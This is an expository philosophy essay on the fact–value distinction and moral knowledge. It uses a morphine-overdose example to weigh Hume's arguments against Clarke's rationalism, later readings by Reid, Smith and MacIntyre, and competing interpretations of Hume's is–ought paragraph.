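# The Fact–Value Distinction and Moral Knowledge: Empiricist and Humean Arguments

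## What it would take to know a moral truth

The fact–value distinction is the claim that statements of value differ in kind from statements of fact, whether in meaning, proof or subject matter. Suppose a doctor injects a patient with morphine and the patient dies. Someone might claim to know both that the dose was lethal and that giving it was wrong. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can know that giving the dose was wrong in the way that a toxicologist can know it was lethal. The modern dispute goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason alone does not discover virtue and vice. Some later philosophers in his tradition went further and denied that there is any moral knowledge.

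To find out whether the morphine killed the patient, the toxicologist measures the amount in the blood, compares it with the amounts found in earlier deaths, and looks for other causes. A colleague who doubts her can repeat the work. People can also investigate facts relevant to whether giving the injection was wrong, such as whether the patient was dying, whether he had asked for it, and what the doctor meant to do. But two people may agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the doctor did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* gives capital punishment as an example, since some people think it fits certain crimes even though they agree with their opponents that it has no general deterrent value.

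People also treat moral questions differently from factual ones, as Wedgwood observes in *Moral epistemology* (2012). They seldom become unsure when others disagree with them about morality, and they seldom defer to someone else's moral judgement as they would to an expert on a matter of fact. A jury will accept a toxicologist's testimony about the dose, but would find it odd if the prosecution called an ethics professor to testify that giving it was wrong. These habits need explaining, but they are weak evidence that there is nothing to know. People may defer so little because they cannot tell who the moral experts are, or because they have a stake in the answer.

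### Belief, truth and justification

Moral knowledge is true moral belief that is justified or reliably formed, and not true by luck. Suppose that giving the dose was wrong. A relative who believes this only because she dislikes the doctor has a true belief but not knowledge, just as a juror who guesses from the defendant's expression that the dose was lethal does not know that it was. Moral knowledge therefore requires a belief, a truth and a sound connection between them, and for each of these, some philosophers have denied that it is possible in morality.

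Cognitivists think that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false, so "giving the dose was wrong" works much as "the dose was lethal" does. Noncognitivists think that someone who says "giving the dose was wrong" is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, or issuing a prescription. Rudolf Carnap, an early twentieth-century logical positivist, took "Killing is evil" to mean the same as "Do not kill". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, he concluded that there could be no moral knowledge and no moral error. This follows from his reading, since nobody can know a command. Later noncognitivists such as Simon Blackburn have tried to justify talk of moral truth in some thinner sense, while still rejecting the idea that moral judgements represent a moral reality.

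One can also accept that the relative has a belief but deny that it is true. Error theorists do this for every judgement that ascribes a moral property. They think no such properties exist, so "giving it was wrong" and "giving it was right" are both false. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) leaves independence out of the core definition and counts as a realist anyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives a reason for this caution, which is that the moral status of an act usually depends on something mental, such as the agent's intentions or the pain that results. Whether the doctor did wrong surely depends on what he intended and what the patient felt, and a realist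 can accept this. The realist's claim is that the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, so if giving the dose was wrong, it would still have been wrong had everyone approved of it.

Moral sceptics hold that there is no moral knowledge. Noncognitivists and error theorists are sceptics in this sense because they deny that there are moral truths to know, though noncognitivists of Blackburn's kind might dispute the label. But a sceptic need not deny moral truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) points out, some moral claims might be true even if nobody can know which. Similarly, it may be true that the patient dreamed of his mother on his last night, even if no one will ever find out.

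### Where the justification could come from

Empiricists hold that all knowledge of the world rests on experience. They can easily account for what the toxicologist knows. To count "giving it was wrong" as knowledge, they must either find the experience it rests on or show that it is true merely by the meaning of its words. Some moral sentences are true in this second way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* defines a priori knowledge as knowledge whose justification needs no experience beyond what it takes to understand the claim, and gives "all murder is wrong" as an example. Few people deny that we can know this a priori, but it is little help in deciding whether the doctor did wrong. If murder is by definition wrongful killing, anyone who doubts that he did wrong will also doubt that he committed murder.

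Moral rationalists make the bolder claim that we discover what is right and wrong by reason alone. Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher of the early eighteenth century, thought that some ways of behaving are fitting and others unfitting, and that any intelligent being will understand which are which. On this view, we need experience to establish that the doctor's injection killed the patient, but we know by reason that killing a patient in one's care is unfitting.

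Clarke was also an early intuitionist. Intuitionists hold that we know some moral truths directly, without inferring them from anything else. Such truths are usually called "self-evident". On the standard account, this means that an adequate understanding of the truth is enough to justify believing it. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* uses two nonmoral examples to distinguish self-evident truths from obvious ones, since the two are easily confused. It is obvious that a heavy object will fall when dropped, but understanding that claim is not enough to justify believing it. It is self-evident that one man can be both father and grandfather of the same child, though it may take a moment's thought to see this. "It is wrong to encourage children to smoke" is not self-evident by this test, because a person could understand it perfectly and know nothing about what smoking does. "Giving it was wrong"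 fails in the same way for anyone who has not heard about the morphine.

Finlay, in *Metaethics* (2012), describes two accounts of what we know directly. Either we know general principles immediately and apply them to cases, or we see immediately that a particular act is right or wrong and reach the principles by abstraction. H. A. Prichard, an Oxford philosopher, wrote in 1912 that a person apprehends a particular obligation as immediately as she apprehends that a three-sided figure must have three angles. His younger contemporary W. D. Ross claimed less. Ross listed seven basic duties, including not harming others and doing them good, and thought it self-evident that each of them counts. He also thought that we come to see the general truth through particular instances of it. Two duties may conflict when a large dose of morphine is the only thing that will end a patient's pain. In such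 conflicts, Ross held, what one ought to do on balance is not self-evident and cannot be derived from the list, so it takes judgement, which can go wrong. Even a convinced intuitionist, then, might not claim to know directly that giving the dose was wrong.

### Three ways for moral knowledge to be separate

People who say that morality is, or is not, "a separate kind of knowledge" may mean different things. They may be talking about a separate subject matter. G. E. Moore held that "good" refers to a non-natural property, so no inventory of natural facts about the injection would include its goodness or badness. They may instead be talking about a separate faculty of discovery. Francis Hutcheson, writing a little before Hume, believed that people detect good and evil through a moral sense, which shows itself in approval and disapproval. Or they may be talking about a separate standard of proof.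 Ross thought that ethics cannot appeal to sense experience to support one theory over another, and that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people" serve as its data in place of observations, whereas educated people's convictions would be poor evidence in chemistry about a lethal dose.

None of these implies the others. Clarke's truths about fittingness are a separate subject, yet we are supposed to grasp them with the same understanding we use in mathematics. Hutcheson's moral sense is a special faculty, but it responds chiefly to benevolence, and whether a doctor is benevolent is an ordinary fact about him.

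Hume agreed with Hutcheson about how people become aware of good and evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that they do so by feeling approval or disapproval from an unbiased point of view, once reason has established the facts. If that awareness amounts to knowledge, it is knowledge that comes through its own faculty. Readers who credit Hume with showing that morality is not a separate kind of knowledge, as many do, therefore need to specify in what sense it is not separate.

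### Three gaps between the two sentences

Arguments against moral knowledge draw on three gaps, which writers on the subject often run together.

The logical gap is that no valid argument leads from premises about what is the case to a conclusion about what ought to be. "The dose was lethal", "the doctor knew it" and "the patient had not consented" do not entail "giving it was wrong" without a premise such as "it is wrong to kill patients without their consent". Hume's Law is the thesis that such an argument always needs a moral premise. The epistemic gap is that we cannot know that premise or any other claim about value. The motivational gap is that belief alone never moves anyone to act. According to the Humean theory of motivation, a doctor who believes that the dose is lethal will withhold it if he wants the patient to live and give it if he wants the patient to die. If he has neither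 desire, the belief will not move him to act.

Even if moral truths can't be derived from non-moral facts, we may still be able to know them. A patient's dose doesn't entail his date of birth, but hospital staff can know the date from another source. Prichard thought morality was like this. He denied that anyone could derive an obligation from statements that mention no obligation, but he thought nobody needed to, because we apprehend our obligations directly. He may have been wrong about how we apprehend them, but his position is consistent. Hume's Law leads to moral scepticism only with the further premise that moral truths can be known only by inference from non-moral facts, and intuitionists reject that premise.

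Whether someone knows something is also a separate question from whether it motivates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a person who judges that an antibiotic will cure an infection but is not moved either way. The person can know this without being motivated by it. A nurse's belief that giving the dose would be wrong, on the other hand, might be enough to stop her without the help of any desire, and still be unjustified. A moral sceptic could say the same of every moral belief, including her own, and still act on hers as firmly as anyone else.

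Whether a moral truth can be deduced from facts is also a separate question from whether believing it motivates. Thomas Nagel and John McDowell reject the Humean theory and think that moral belief can itself give rise to motivation. If they are right, the nurse's belief can move her to refrain, but it doesn't follow that she could have deduced that belief from the pharmacology. Or suppose, implausibly, that "wrong" simply meant "causing a death to which the victim did not consent". Then the wrongness of the act would follow validly from the medical record, but a poisoner could accept the proof without being moved to stop.

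One well-known argument does go from motivation to a conclusion about knowledge, but it needs an extra premise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral epistemology, the argument is that moral knowledge requires some moral judgements to be beliefs; moral judgements by themselves necessarily give us some motivation; beliefs by themselves never do; so moral judgements are not beliefs, and moral knowledge is impossible. The argument is valid. The extra premise is the one about moral judgements, known as moral internalism, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is somewhat motivated to do it, and anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is somewhat motivated to avoid it. A second nurse might say "giving it would be wrong" and feel no reluctance. An internalist must say that she is insincere or is not really making a moral judgement. Opponents of internalism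 will call her an amoralist, someone who can say correctly what is right and wrong but is not moved by it. If such people are possible, moral judgements can be beliefs even if, as the Humean theory holds, beliefs by themselves never motivate, and the argument does not rule out moral knowledge. Michael Smith and Peter Railton both accept the Humean theory, and both are moral realists.

### Ordinary knowledge or none

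If morality has no subject matter, faculty or standard of proof of its own, then what we call moral knowledge is either ordinary knowledge or not knowledge at all.

Railton, Richard Boyd and David Brink have defended versions of the view that moral facts are natural facts, or at least fit comfortably among them. On the simplest version, ethical naturalism, "giving it was wrong" reports a natural fact, perhaps a very complicated one about harm, need and trust, which people discover the way they discover other complicated facts. Moral disagreement could then last for generations for the same reason that disagreement over hard scientific questions does. Sayre-McCord (1998), in *Moral knowledge*, notes that defenders of moral knowledge standardly compare moral opinions, and the evidence for them, with those in logic, mathematics, science, psychology and history.

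Carnap would have agreed with Railton that there is no special moral knowledge, but he would have meant almost the opposite. Denying that morality is a separate kind of knowledge therefore cannot by itself support scepticism. A sceptic must also show that the judgement that giving the dose was wrong is not a belief, not true or not justified. If Hume was right that reason alone does not discover vice, the relative's justification cannot have come from reason alone. It might still have come from experience, if feeling disapproval from an unbiased point of view can be a way of finding something out.

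## Murder and the oak sapling: Hume's arguments that reason does not discover vice

Samuel Clarke thought that someone who denies the difference between right and wrong makes the same sort of mistake as someone who denies that a whole is equal to all its parts. He defended this view in his second series of Boyle lectures, which he published in 1706 as *A Discourse concerning the Unchangeable Obligations of Natural Religion*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke*, the lectures made him one of the best-known philosophers in England.

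In *Proposition I* of the *Discourse*, Clarke traced the fitness and unfitness of ways of behaving to people's relations to one another. For example, it is fitter to save an innocent man in one's power, even without having promised him anything, than to kill him unprovoked. Clarke thought this as plain as any proportion in geometry, and as binding on God as on human beings. He also thought that whoever understands what is fit will act on it, unless self-interest or passion has corrupted his will. He answered those who pointed to moral disagreement by comparing it to a painter's shading of red into blue, which can be so gradual that no eye can find the boundary even though the two colours are different.

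Hume thought that reason alone could not discover vice, because reason does only two things. It compares ideas, as when someone works out that three threes are nine, and it infers matters of fact, as when a toxicologist works out what killed a patient. So if reason alone could discover that an act is vicious, the act's vice would have to be either a relation we can demonstrate or a fact we can infer. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume argued that it is neither.

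Hume counted only four relations that anyone can demonstrate with certainty: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in quality, and proportions in quantity or number. All four hold between lifeless objects as well as between people, so if vice consisted in any of them, a stone could be vicious. Clarke could have answered that fitness was a fifth relation. Hume wrote that he could not refute such a claim until someone told him what the relation was.

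### The oak and the animals

Hume compared a man who murders his father to a sapling that grows from an oak's acorn, overtops the oak and kills it. He asked what relation exists between the man and his father that does not exist between the sapling and the oak. In both cases, one thing brings another into existence, and the second then destroys the first. Yet nobody thinks the sapling did wrong. Hume concluded that if the relations are the same and only the man is guilty, we do not learn of his guilt by discovering the relations.

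Hume argued that the relations are the same in both cases, even though the man, unlike the sapling, meant to kill his father. He held that the man's will is only the cause of those relations, just as the laws of matter and motion are their cause in the sapling's case.

This reply is hard to accept. The man's intention did cause the killing, but it was also an intention about someone he knew to be his father and wanted dead. No tree stands in that relation to anything. Hume himself required that any relation on which morality rests hold only between what goes on in a mind and things outside it, since otherwise lifeless objects could be guilty. He found it difficult to imagine such a relation, but intending someone's death seems to be one.

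Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, defends Hume on this point. He grants that oaks and people obviously differ, but says that Hume's opponent must express the differences in relations that can figure in a demonstration. Hume thought that ideas were something like mental pictures and that demonstration compared them, much as geometers compare figures. Probably no one could pick out an intention to kill using only Hume's four relations of resemblance, contrariety, degree and number. But Millgram also says that philosophers can no longer accept the theory of ideas on which Hume's arguments here depend. Logicians now reason about relations of every kind, so a present-day rationalist need not reduce an intention to these four.

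Even so, the rationalist must explain how someone who knows that the man intended his father's death gets from there to the conclusion that he did wrong. Clarke would say that she sees directly that such an act is unfit, and Hume would ask which things she is comparing. The sapling example does not help settle this, because neither side thinks the sapling intended anything. Hume agreed that states of mind matter. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, he says that an action is vicious only as a sign of some lasting quality of character.

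Hume's second example is stronger because it concerns creatures that have wills. People condemn incest in human beings but don't blame animals for mating with their siblings. Hume rejected as circular the explanation that animals are innocent because they lack the reason to see that incest is vicious. In an argument he called "entirely decisive", he replied that the vice must exist before anyone can perceive it. If it consisted in the relations alone, the animals' behaviour would therefore be as vicious as ours, and they would merely be unaware of it.

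Hume's charge of circularity defeats the answer he considered, but a rationalist can give a better one. The animals do not know the non-moral fact that they are siblings. Most people would judge Oedipus, who did not know that the man he killed was his father, differently from a son who knew. If incest is wrong partly because the participants know they are related, then animals are innocent because they lack that knowledge, and this explanation is not circular.

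### Where the vice is

The other possibility was that vice is a matter of fact. Hume asked his readers to examine a wilful murder from every side. He said they would find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts. "The vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object," he wrote. A person finds it only by looking into himself and noticing a feeling of disapproval towards the murder, which is a fact about the observer.

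Readers who think they can see the vice in the murder will say that Hume has assumed they can't, and those who think vice is just malice will say that he found it when he listed the murderer's motives. Millgram agrees that the argument seems to beg the question on a first reading, and he again defends it by appeal to Hume's theory of ideas. On that theory, an idea gets its content from whatever caused it, if it resembles that cause. The idea of vice is an idea of something repugnant. The observer's disapproval resembles repugnance and nothing in the stabbing does, so the idea must be a copy of the disapproval.

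Millgram also argues that if disapproval is only something like a sick feeling in the stomach, it seems too simple to supply everything people mean by "vicious". But if it includes the thought that the murderer deserves blame, it is no longer just a feeling.

Hume used the same method on causation. When he looked at a cause and its effect, he found that they were next to each other and that the cause came first, but he found no necessity connecting them. He traced the idea of necessity to a feeling in the observer, who has come to expect the second event after seeing the first. By this reasoning, when morphine kills a patient, the necessity is in the observer and not in the morphine. Hume still treated causal inference as one of the two proper uses of reason, and he did not conclude that nobody can know what killed the patient. So even if the idea of vice comes from the observer's feelings,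 it doesn't follow that nobody can know that an act was vicious.

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume's, objected to the claim that moral approval is only a feeling. He argued in *Morals*, an essay he published in 1788, that approval contains a judgement and that the feeling depends on this judgement. Suppose I admire a man for exerting himself in a good cause. If someone convinces me that he took a bribe to do it, my admiration and the pleasure that came with it will vanish. A headache does not vanish in this way, because it isn't based on any belief about the world.

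Hume could accept everything in this example. I learned that the man took a bribe, which is an ordinary fact, and Hume always allowed that reason has to establish the facts before we can properly approve or disapprove. Reid needs a case in which someone's moral judgement changes before their feeling does, or without any change in feeling. Such cases seem to exist. A person may be convinced by an argument that eating meat is wrong and feel no disapproval of it for months. Hume might answer that she does feel some, since he thought that moral feelings are often so gentle that we mistake them for ideas. But if a feeling can be too faint to notice, it is hard to see how anyone could test for it.

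Reid also compared two sentences. "That man did well and worthily" is about the man, whereas "That man's conduct gave me a very agreeable feeling" is about the speaker. I can contradict the first without offending anyone, but if I contradict the second, I accuse the speaker of lying about his own feelings. This is a good objection to the view that a moral judgement reports the speaker's feelings, a view Hume came close to stating when he said what we mean by calling an act vicious. But it does not affect noncognitivists, who say that "he did well" expresses approval without reporting it, as cheering at a football match does.

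### What moves a person to act

Hume's first argument has had the most influence on later philosophers. It starts from the claim that morals influence what people do. Hume said that there would otherwise be no point in teaching them, and that experience shows people often hold back from an act because they think it unjust. He then argued that because reason alone never influences what people do, moral distinctions do not come from reason alone.

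Earlier in the *Treatise*, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume gave three arguments for the claim about reason. In the first, he considers abstract reasoning, such as arithmetic, and reasoning about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his account with another man, but the total matters to him only because he wants to pay what he owes or to know what he can buy. The same is true of reasoning about causes and effects. If someone is indifferent both to his health and to a certain fruit, learning that the fruit is good for his health will not lead him to eat it. People use reasoning to work out how to get what they want, but the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain.

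The second argument builds on the first. Only an impulse can hold back another impulse, so if reason produces none, it can't resist a passion. Hume thought that when people say reason stopped them from doing something rash, it was a calm passion, such as benevolence or the love of life, which they mistook for reason because it caused so little disturbance.

Hume's third argument is that a passion does not represent anything. He said that a man's anger no more refers to something else than his thirst or height does. Only what represents the world can be true or false, so a passion can't contradict reason. We may call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, as when someone longs for a bad-tasting fruit because he thinks it tastes good, or if it leads him to choose a means that will not work. Even then, the belief is at fault. Hume concluded that someone who prefers the destruction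 of the whole world to a scratch on his finger does not go against reason. He never said outright whether a man who wants something but refuses to take the only means to it acts contrary to reason, and his interpreters still disagree.

The third argument is open to doubt, because anger does seem to be about something. A woman whose friend has betrayed her is angry with the friend about the betrayal. Defenders of Hume may say, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* does, that her anger responds to the betrayal but does not represent it. Hume also applied the argument to actions, which he said cannot be true or false, and so cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. But even if his defenders are right about anger, it does not follow that reason cannot discover which actions are wrong. An injection can't be true or false, but a toxicologist can find out whether the statement "the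 injection was lethal" is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hume's two premises together support his conclusion only if moral judgements move people by themselves, without help from any other passion. Hume gave no support for that claim. His examples show only that people who think an act unjust often avoid it, and they may do so because they also want to be just or fear disgrace.

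"Influence" also seems to change its meaning between the premises. If it means "cause", Hume has to show that no conclusion of reasoning ever causes anyone to act. But he held that we can learn what causes what only from experience, so he could not rule this out in advance, and elsewhere in the *Treatise* he says that beliefs about coming pleasure and pain do cause passions. If he meant instead that an action is never the logical conclusion of a piece of reasoning, his claim is more plausible. But actions are not the logical conclusions of moral judgements either, so in this sense the premise that morals influence action is false.

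The last step is doubtful as well. Hume said that "an active principle can never be founded on an inactive", so if reason alone cannot produce action and moral judgement can, then reason alone cannot produce moral judgement. But the principle is not true in general. A caterpillar can't fly, yet it turns into a butterfly, which can. Reason might likewise be unable to move anyone directly but able to produce moral judgements, which then do. To exclude this, Hume would need to show that reason cannot move people even indirectly, by way of a moral judgement. His examples of the merchant and the fruit don't show that, because neither involves moral reasoning.

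Some commentators avoid these problems by reading the argument more modestly. On their reading, Hume shows only that comparing ideas is a different process from telling virtue from vice. This would still be an objection to Clarke, who thought that we tell them apart by comparing ideas, but it would not show that moral judgements cannot be beliefs.

### Smith's three claims

The modern form of the argument asks what kind of mental state moral judgements are, not where they come from. The philosopher Michael Smith set it out in *The Moral Problem* (1994) as a puzzle about cognitivism, moral internalism and the Humean theory of motivation, each attractive on its own. As he understood the Humean theory, a person can always have a belief without the desire that would lead her to act on it.

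Suppose a nurse judges that it would be wrong to give a certain dose. If cognitivism is true, her judgment is a belief. If internalism is true, she must be somewhat reluctant to give the dose. But if the Humean theory is true, her reluctance depends on a desire she might not have had, whatever she believed. So the three claims cannot all be true.

Smith defended the Humean theory by developing Hume's idea that a passion does not represent anything. He argued that beliefs and desires differ in what happens when they fail to match the world. A nurse who believes that her patient is asleep will normally stop believing it when she sees that his eyes are open. If she wants him to be asleep, she may go on wanting it and dim the lights. On this account, a desire can be about the patient without being an attempt to describe him, whereas Hume's version required it to be a feeling that is not about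 anything, like thirst.

Noncognitivists solve the puzzle by denying that moral judgements are beliefs. They say that to judge the dose wrong is to take an attitude against it, which explains the nurse's reluctance. But they then have to explain why people argue about moral judgements and call them true or false. Externalists, such as David Brink, give up internalism instead. On their view, the nurse is reluctant because she also wants to do what is right, a desire that an amoralist lacks. Smith objected that this misdescribes good people, because a good nurse cares about her patient and not just about doing whatever happens to be right.

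John McDowell and others reject the Humean theory. They think a kind person sees another's distress in a way that is itself enough to move her. But people in deep depression sometimes seem to keep all their moral beliefs while losing the will to act on them. A Humean will take this as evidence that the belief and the desire were separate. McDowell could reply that a depressed person no longer sees the distress in quite the same way.

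Smith's own solution was to weaken internalism. He took the judgement that an act is right to be, roughly, a belief that one would want to do it if one were fully rational. Someone can believe this and still not want to do the act, but she is then irrational by her own standards. Internalism then holds only for people who are rational in this respect, and it no longer conflicts with the other two claims. Hume could hardly have accepted this solution, since he denied that a desire, or the lack of one, can be contrary to reason unless it depends on a false belief.

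None of the three claims is obviously false, so the argument from motivation does not by itself rule out moral knowledge. It is also not clear that Hume thought it did.

### What Hume left standing

Hume compared vice and virtue to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which, according to the science of his time, are perceptions in the mind and not qualities in objects. He called his finding a considerable advance, though with little or no effect on practice. The comparison does not obviously support moral scepticism. Redness may depend on how human eyes work, but people still know that ripe tomatoes are red, and they can correct mistakes about colour made in bad light by looking again in better light.

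Hume thought that people correct their moral feelings in a similar way. He held that we approve and disapprove by sympathy, which is stronger towards friends than strangers and towards the living than the long dead, so he had to explain why moral judgements are as steady as they are. He noted in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* that a faithful servant may stir more affection in us than Marcus Brutus does in a history book. But we don't call the servant the better man, because we know that we would admire Brutus more if we were as close to him. Likewise, a beautiful face gives us less pleasure at twenty paces, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful.

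We make these corrections by adopting what Hume called a common point of view. We set aside our own interests and sympathise with the people who deal with the person we are judging. For instance, a man who hates his neighbour for beating him in a lawsuit would have to ask how the neighbour's character affects the neighbour's family, friends and clients. He might then have to admit that the neighbour is honest, even if he never comes to like him.

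Hume noticed that our feelings often do not change when our moral judgements do. He said that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language where the sentiments resist change. But if we can correct what we say without changing what we feel, a sincere moral judgement may do little to move us, which weakens the premise that morals influence action by themselves. Hume would answer that the corrected judgement involves a calm passion, although he admitted that our other passions often do not follow that judgement.

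Hume said that when we correct our judgements for distance, and blame a crime in ancient history as much as one committed nearby last week, we mean that we know the ancient crime would arouse equally strong disapproval if it were as close to us. That sounds like a belief that could be true or false, but many readers think Hume held that moral judgements are not beliefs at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four main readings of Hume's view of moral judgement, each with some support in his writing. On the first, which Simon Blackburn and others have defended, a moral judgement either is a feeling or expresses one. It states no fact, so there would be nothing to know. On the second, a moral judgement describes feelings, either those the speaker has or those she would have from the common point of view. If it describes only her current feelings, she can know that it is true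 just by attending to them. But Reid's objection then applies, because two people who seemed to disagree about a murder would each be talking about themselves.

The third reading, which J. L. Mackie once proposed, avoids this problem. On this reading, to call a trait vicious is to say that it is the kind of trait that causes disapproval in a suitable observer. Whether cruelty does so is an empirical question about cruelty and human beings, which people can investigate and get wrong. The man who lost the lawsuit may think his neighbour vicious and later discover that only resentment made him think so.

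The fourth reading distinguishes the feeling of disapproval from a moral belief that goes with it. Nicholas Capaldi takes the belief to be about people's moral feelings, so moral knowledge would be knowledge of human psychology. Rachel Cohon takes it to be an idea that copies the feeling and represents the act as having the quality one experiences in disapproving, much as the idea of red represents a tomato as having the colour one sees. Moral knowledge would then be more like knowing a thing's colour from having seen it in good light.

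Hume's arguments against Clarke are compatible with moral knowledge on some of these readings, though not of a kind that Clarke would have recognised. Clarke thought that right and wrong would be the same for any rational being, including one that felt nothing. If vice depends on how human beings are made, such a being may have nothing to discover except that human beings disapprove of certain things. There may not even be a single answer for human beings, if two people who both take up the common point of view can still feel differently about the same act. Hume thought that no nation or person had ever been wholly without moral feelings, but that empirical claim, even if true, does not guarantee that everyone's feelings would agree.

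A person might know that murder arouses disapproval in every impartial observer and still ask whether he ought to refrain from it. Hume ended his discussion of reason and morals with a paragraph about the step from "is" to "ought", and some readers think he meant to rule out any such inference.

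## Hume's paragraph on "is" and "ought": what it claims

In a five-sentence paragraph, Hume says that every writer on morality he has met with begins by reasoning in the ordinary way, and proves that there is a God or makes observations about human affairs. Then the writer stops saying what is the case, and every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". A preacher might argue that God made us, and then announce that we ought to obey him. Hume says that readers hardly notice the change but that it matters a great deal. He asks writers to explain how an "ought" can be "a deduction" from statements entirely different from it, which he says "seems altogether inconceivable". He is sure that a little attention to this step would overturn "all the vulgar systems of morality" and show that reason does not perceive the difference between vice and virtue.

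Until the middle of the twentieth century, most commentators took Hume to mean that nobody can legitimately infer an "ought" from an "is". The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare was calling this thesis "Hume's Law" by 1954. In 1959 Alasdair MacIntyre replied that if Hume did mean this, he was the first to break his own law. Aimatsu, a commentator on the paragraph, says many have since found this charge persuasive. MacIntyre thought Hume had never believed in the law, not that he had broken it through carelessness.

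### The disputed words

Hume says that "ought" expresses a "new relation or affirmation". Earlier in the section, he used "relation" for things like resemblance, and challenged the rationalists to point out a new one in which vice might consist. Here, by "relation", he probably means only the word that joins the subject of a sentence to the rest of it, as "is" does in "the monk is humble". Logicians of his time called this word the copula, and Hume writes of the "copulations of propositions". Pigden, in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, observes that "copulation" means sex everywhere else in Hume's works, and takes the technical use as a sign that Hume is making a point about logic.

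Today a deduction is an argument whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Qu uses Hume's own writing to show that the word usually covered any inference in Hume's time. Hume wrote of "deducing general maxims from a comparison of particular instances", which is reasoning from experience. His term for a strict proof was "demonstration", which does not appear in his paragraph on "is" and "ought".

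According to Qu, Pigden argues in another essay that Hume sometimes used "deduction" in the strict sense, and cites a passage where Hume calls his conclusions about the idea of causal power "evident deductions" from his principles. But Qu points out that Hume reached those conclusions by eliminating the other possible sources of the idea. A woman reasons the same way when she decides that her daughter must have broken a bowl, because her husband was out and the dog can't open cupboards. Her reasoning is good, but it doesn't prove her conclusion. Qu is probably right about how Hume used the word, but that alone doesn't settle whether Hume thought the inference from "is" to "ought" impossible or only unexplained.

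That depends more on how one reads "seems altogether inconceivable". MacIntyre took "seems" literally, which leaves room for Hume to go on to show how the inference is possible. Defenders of Hume's Law read it as understatement. Hume also wrote that it "seems evident" to him that we do not know the essence of the mind, and he was not expressing doubt.

Hume probably used "vulgar" to mean common, not coarse, but commentators disagree about whose systems he had in mind. Osmola and Załuski's survey, *"Is" and "Ought" in Hume's and Kant's Philosophy*, reports that some name the rationalists, such as Clarke. MacIntyre thought the main target was the religious morality of the day. Sophie Botros includes even Francis Hutcheson, Hume's ally against the rationalists. Her reading fits Hume's reference to "every system" he had met with, since he certainly knew Hutcheson's.

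### A ban on inference

Hare, Antony Flew and Pigden all think that Hume ruled out logical deductions from "is" to "ought". Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, explains why Hume could state this without arguing for it. Logicians of the time taught that the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion. By that standard, an argument with "ought" in its conclusion but not in its premises is invalid.

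Pigden distinguishes this from the stronger claim that moral conclusions can't follow from facts even with the help of definitions. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid by logic alone, because it has the same form as "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers". Adding the definition of "bachelor" makes it valid. In the same way, a definition of "virtue" or "ought" might let us infer a moral conclusion from facts. On Pigden's reading, Hume never denied that such definitions exist.

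Pigden argues that this seemingly small point could overturn systems of morality because many of Hume's contemporaries thought morality could be demonstrated from self-evident truths. By the end of the section, Hume believed he had shown that no moral truth of any substance is self-evident. A rationalist could still hope to derive morality from self-evident truths of another kind, such as truths about God, but the paragraph on "is" and "ought" rules this out.

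Qu and Nicholas Sturgeon think that Hume ruled out any legitimate inference from "is" alone to "ought", even one that makes its conclusion only probable. Qu relies partly on the wide sense of "deduction" and partly on the end of the paragraph, where Hume says that reason does not perceive the difference between vice and virtue. Reason, for Hume, includes reasoning from experience, so ruling out strict proofs would not be enough to establish this. Pigden could reply that the paragraph only had to complete a longer argument, since Hume had already argued, in the case of wilful murder, that vice is not a matter of fact we can infer.

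### A request that Hume could meet

MacIntyre, Geoffrey Hunter and Annette Baier deny that Hume ruled out inferring "ought" from "is". They think he asked for an explanation that other writers had failed to give and then gave one himself. According to Botwinick's *Hume on Is-Ought*, MacIntyre's version is that we may infer what we ought to do from facts about what people agree is in the public interest. On this reading, we need no further premise that we ought to do whatever is in everyone's long-term interest, because that is part of what "ought" means. Hunter thought that moral judgements, for Hume, simply report the speaker's feelings. They are then factual statements themselves, so only writers who take them for something else need to explain how they can follow from facts.

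Hume's word "subvert" is evidence against this reading. As Qu says, pointing out that a colleague's paper needs an argument for one of its premises does not subvert the paper. A defender of MacIntyre could answer that the vulgar systems are beyond repair because they base the explanation on the wrong things, such as God's will or the fitness of things. But Hume does not say this in the paragraph.

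Botwinick also points to a footnote about William Wollaston, a rationalist who held that wrong actions are a kind of falsehood. On this view, a thief who uses another man's goods as his own declares, in effect, that they are his. Hume offered to grant all this if Wollaston could explain why such a falsehood is immoral. He was asking Wollaston to add a moral premise about falsehood to his fact about theft. This is good evidence that Hume expected other people to supply moral premises, whatever he did himself.

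### Feeling first

Rachel Cohon reads the paragraph as about how we first discover virtue and vice. On this reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has never felt approval or disapproval cannot get the ideas of virtue and vice by reasoning from facts. But someone who has had these feelings, and so has the ideas, may infer that a trait is a vice from facts about how such traits affect observers' feelings. Similarly, a man who has never seen red can't work out what it looks like from a physics textbook, but people who have seen it can use an instrument to tell which of two distant stars is redder.

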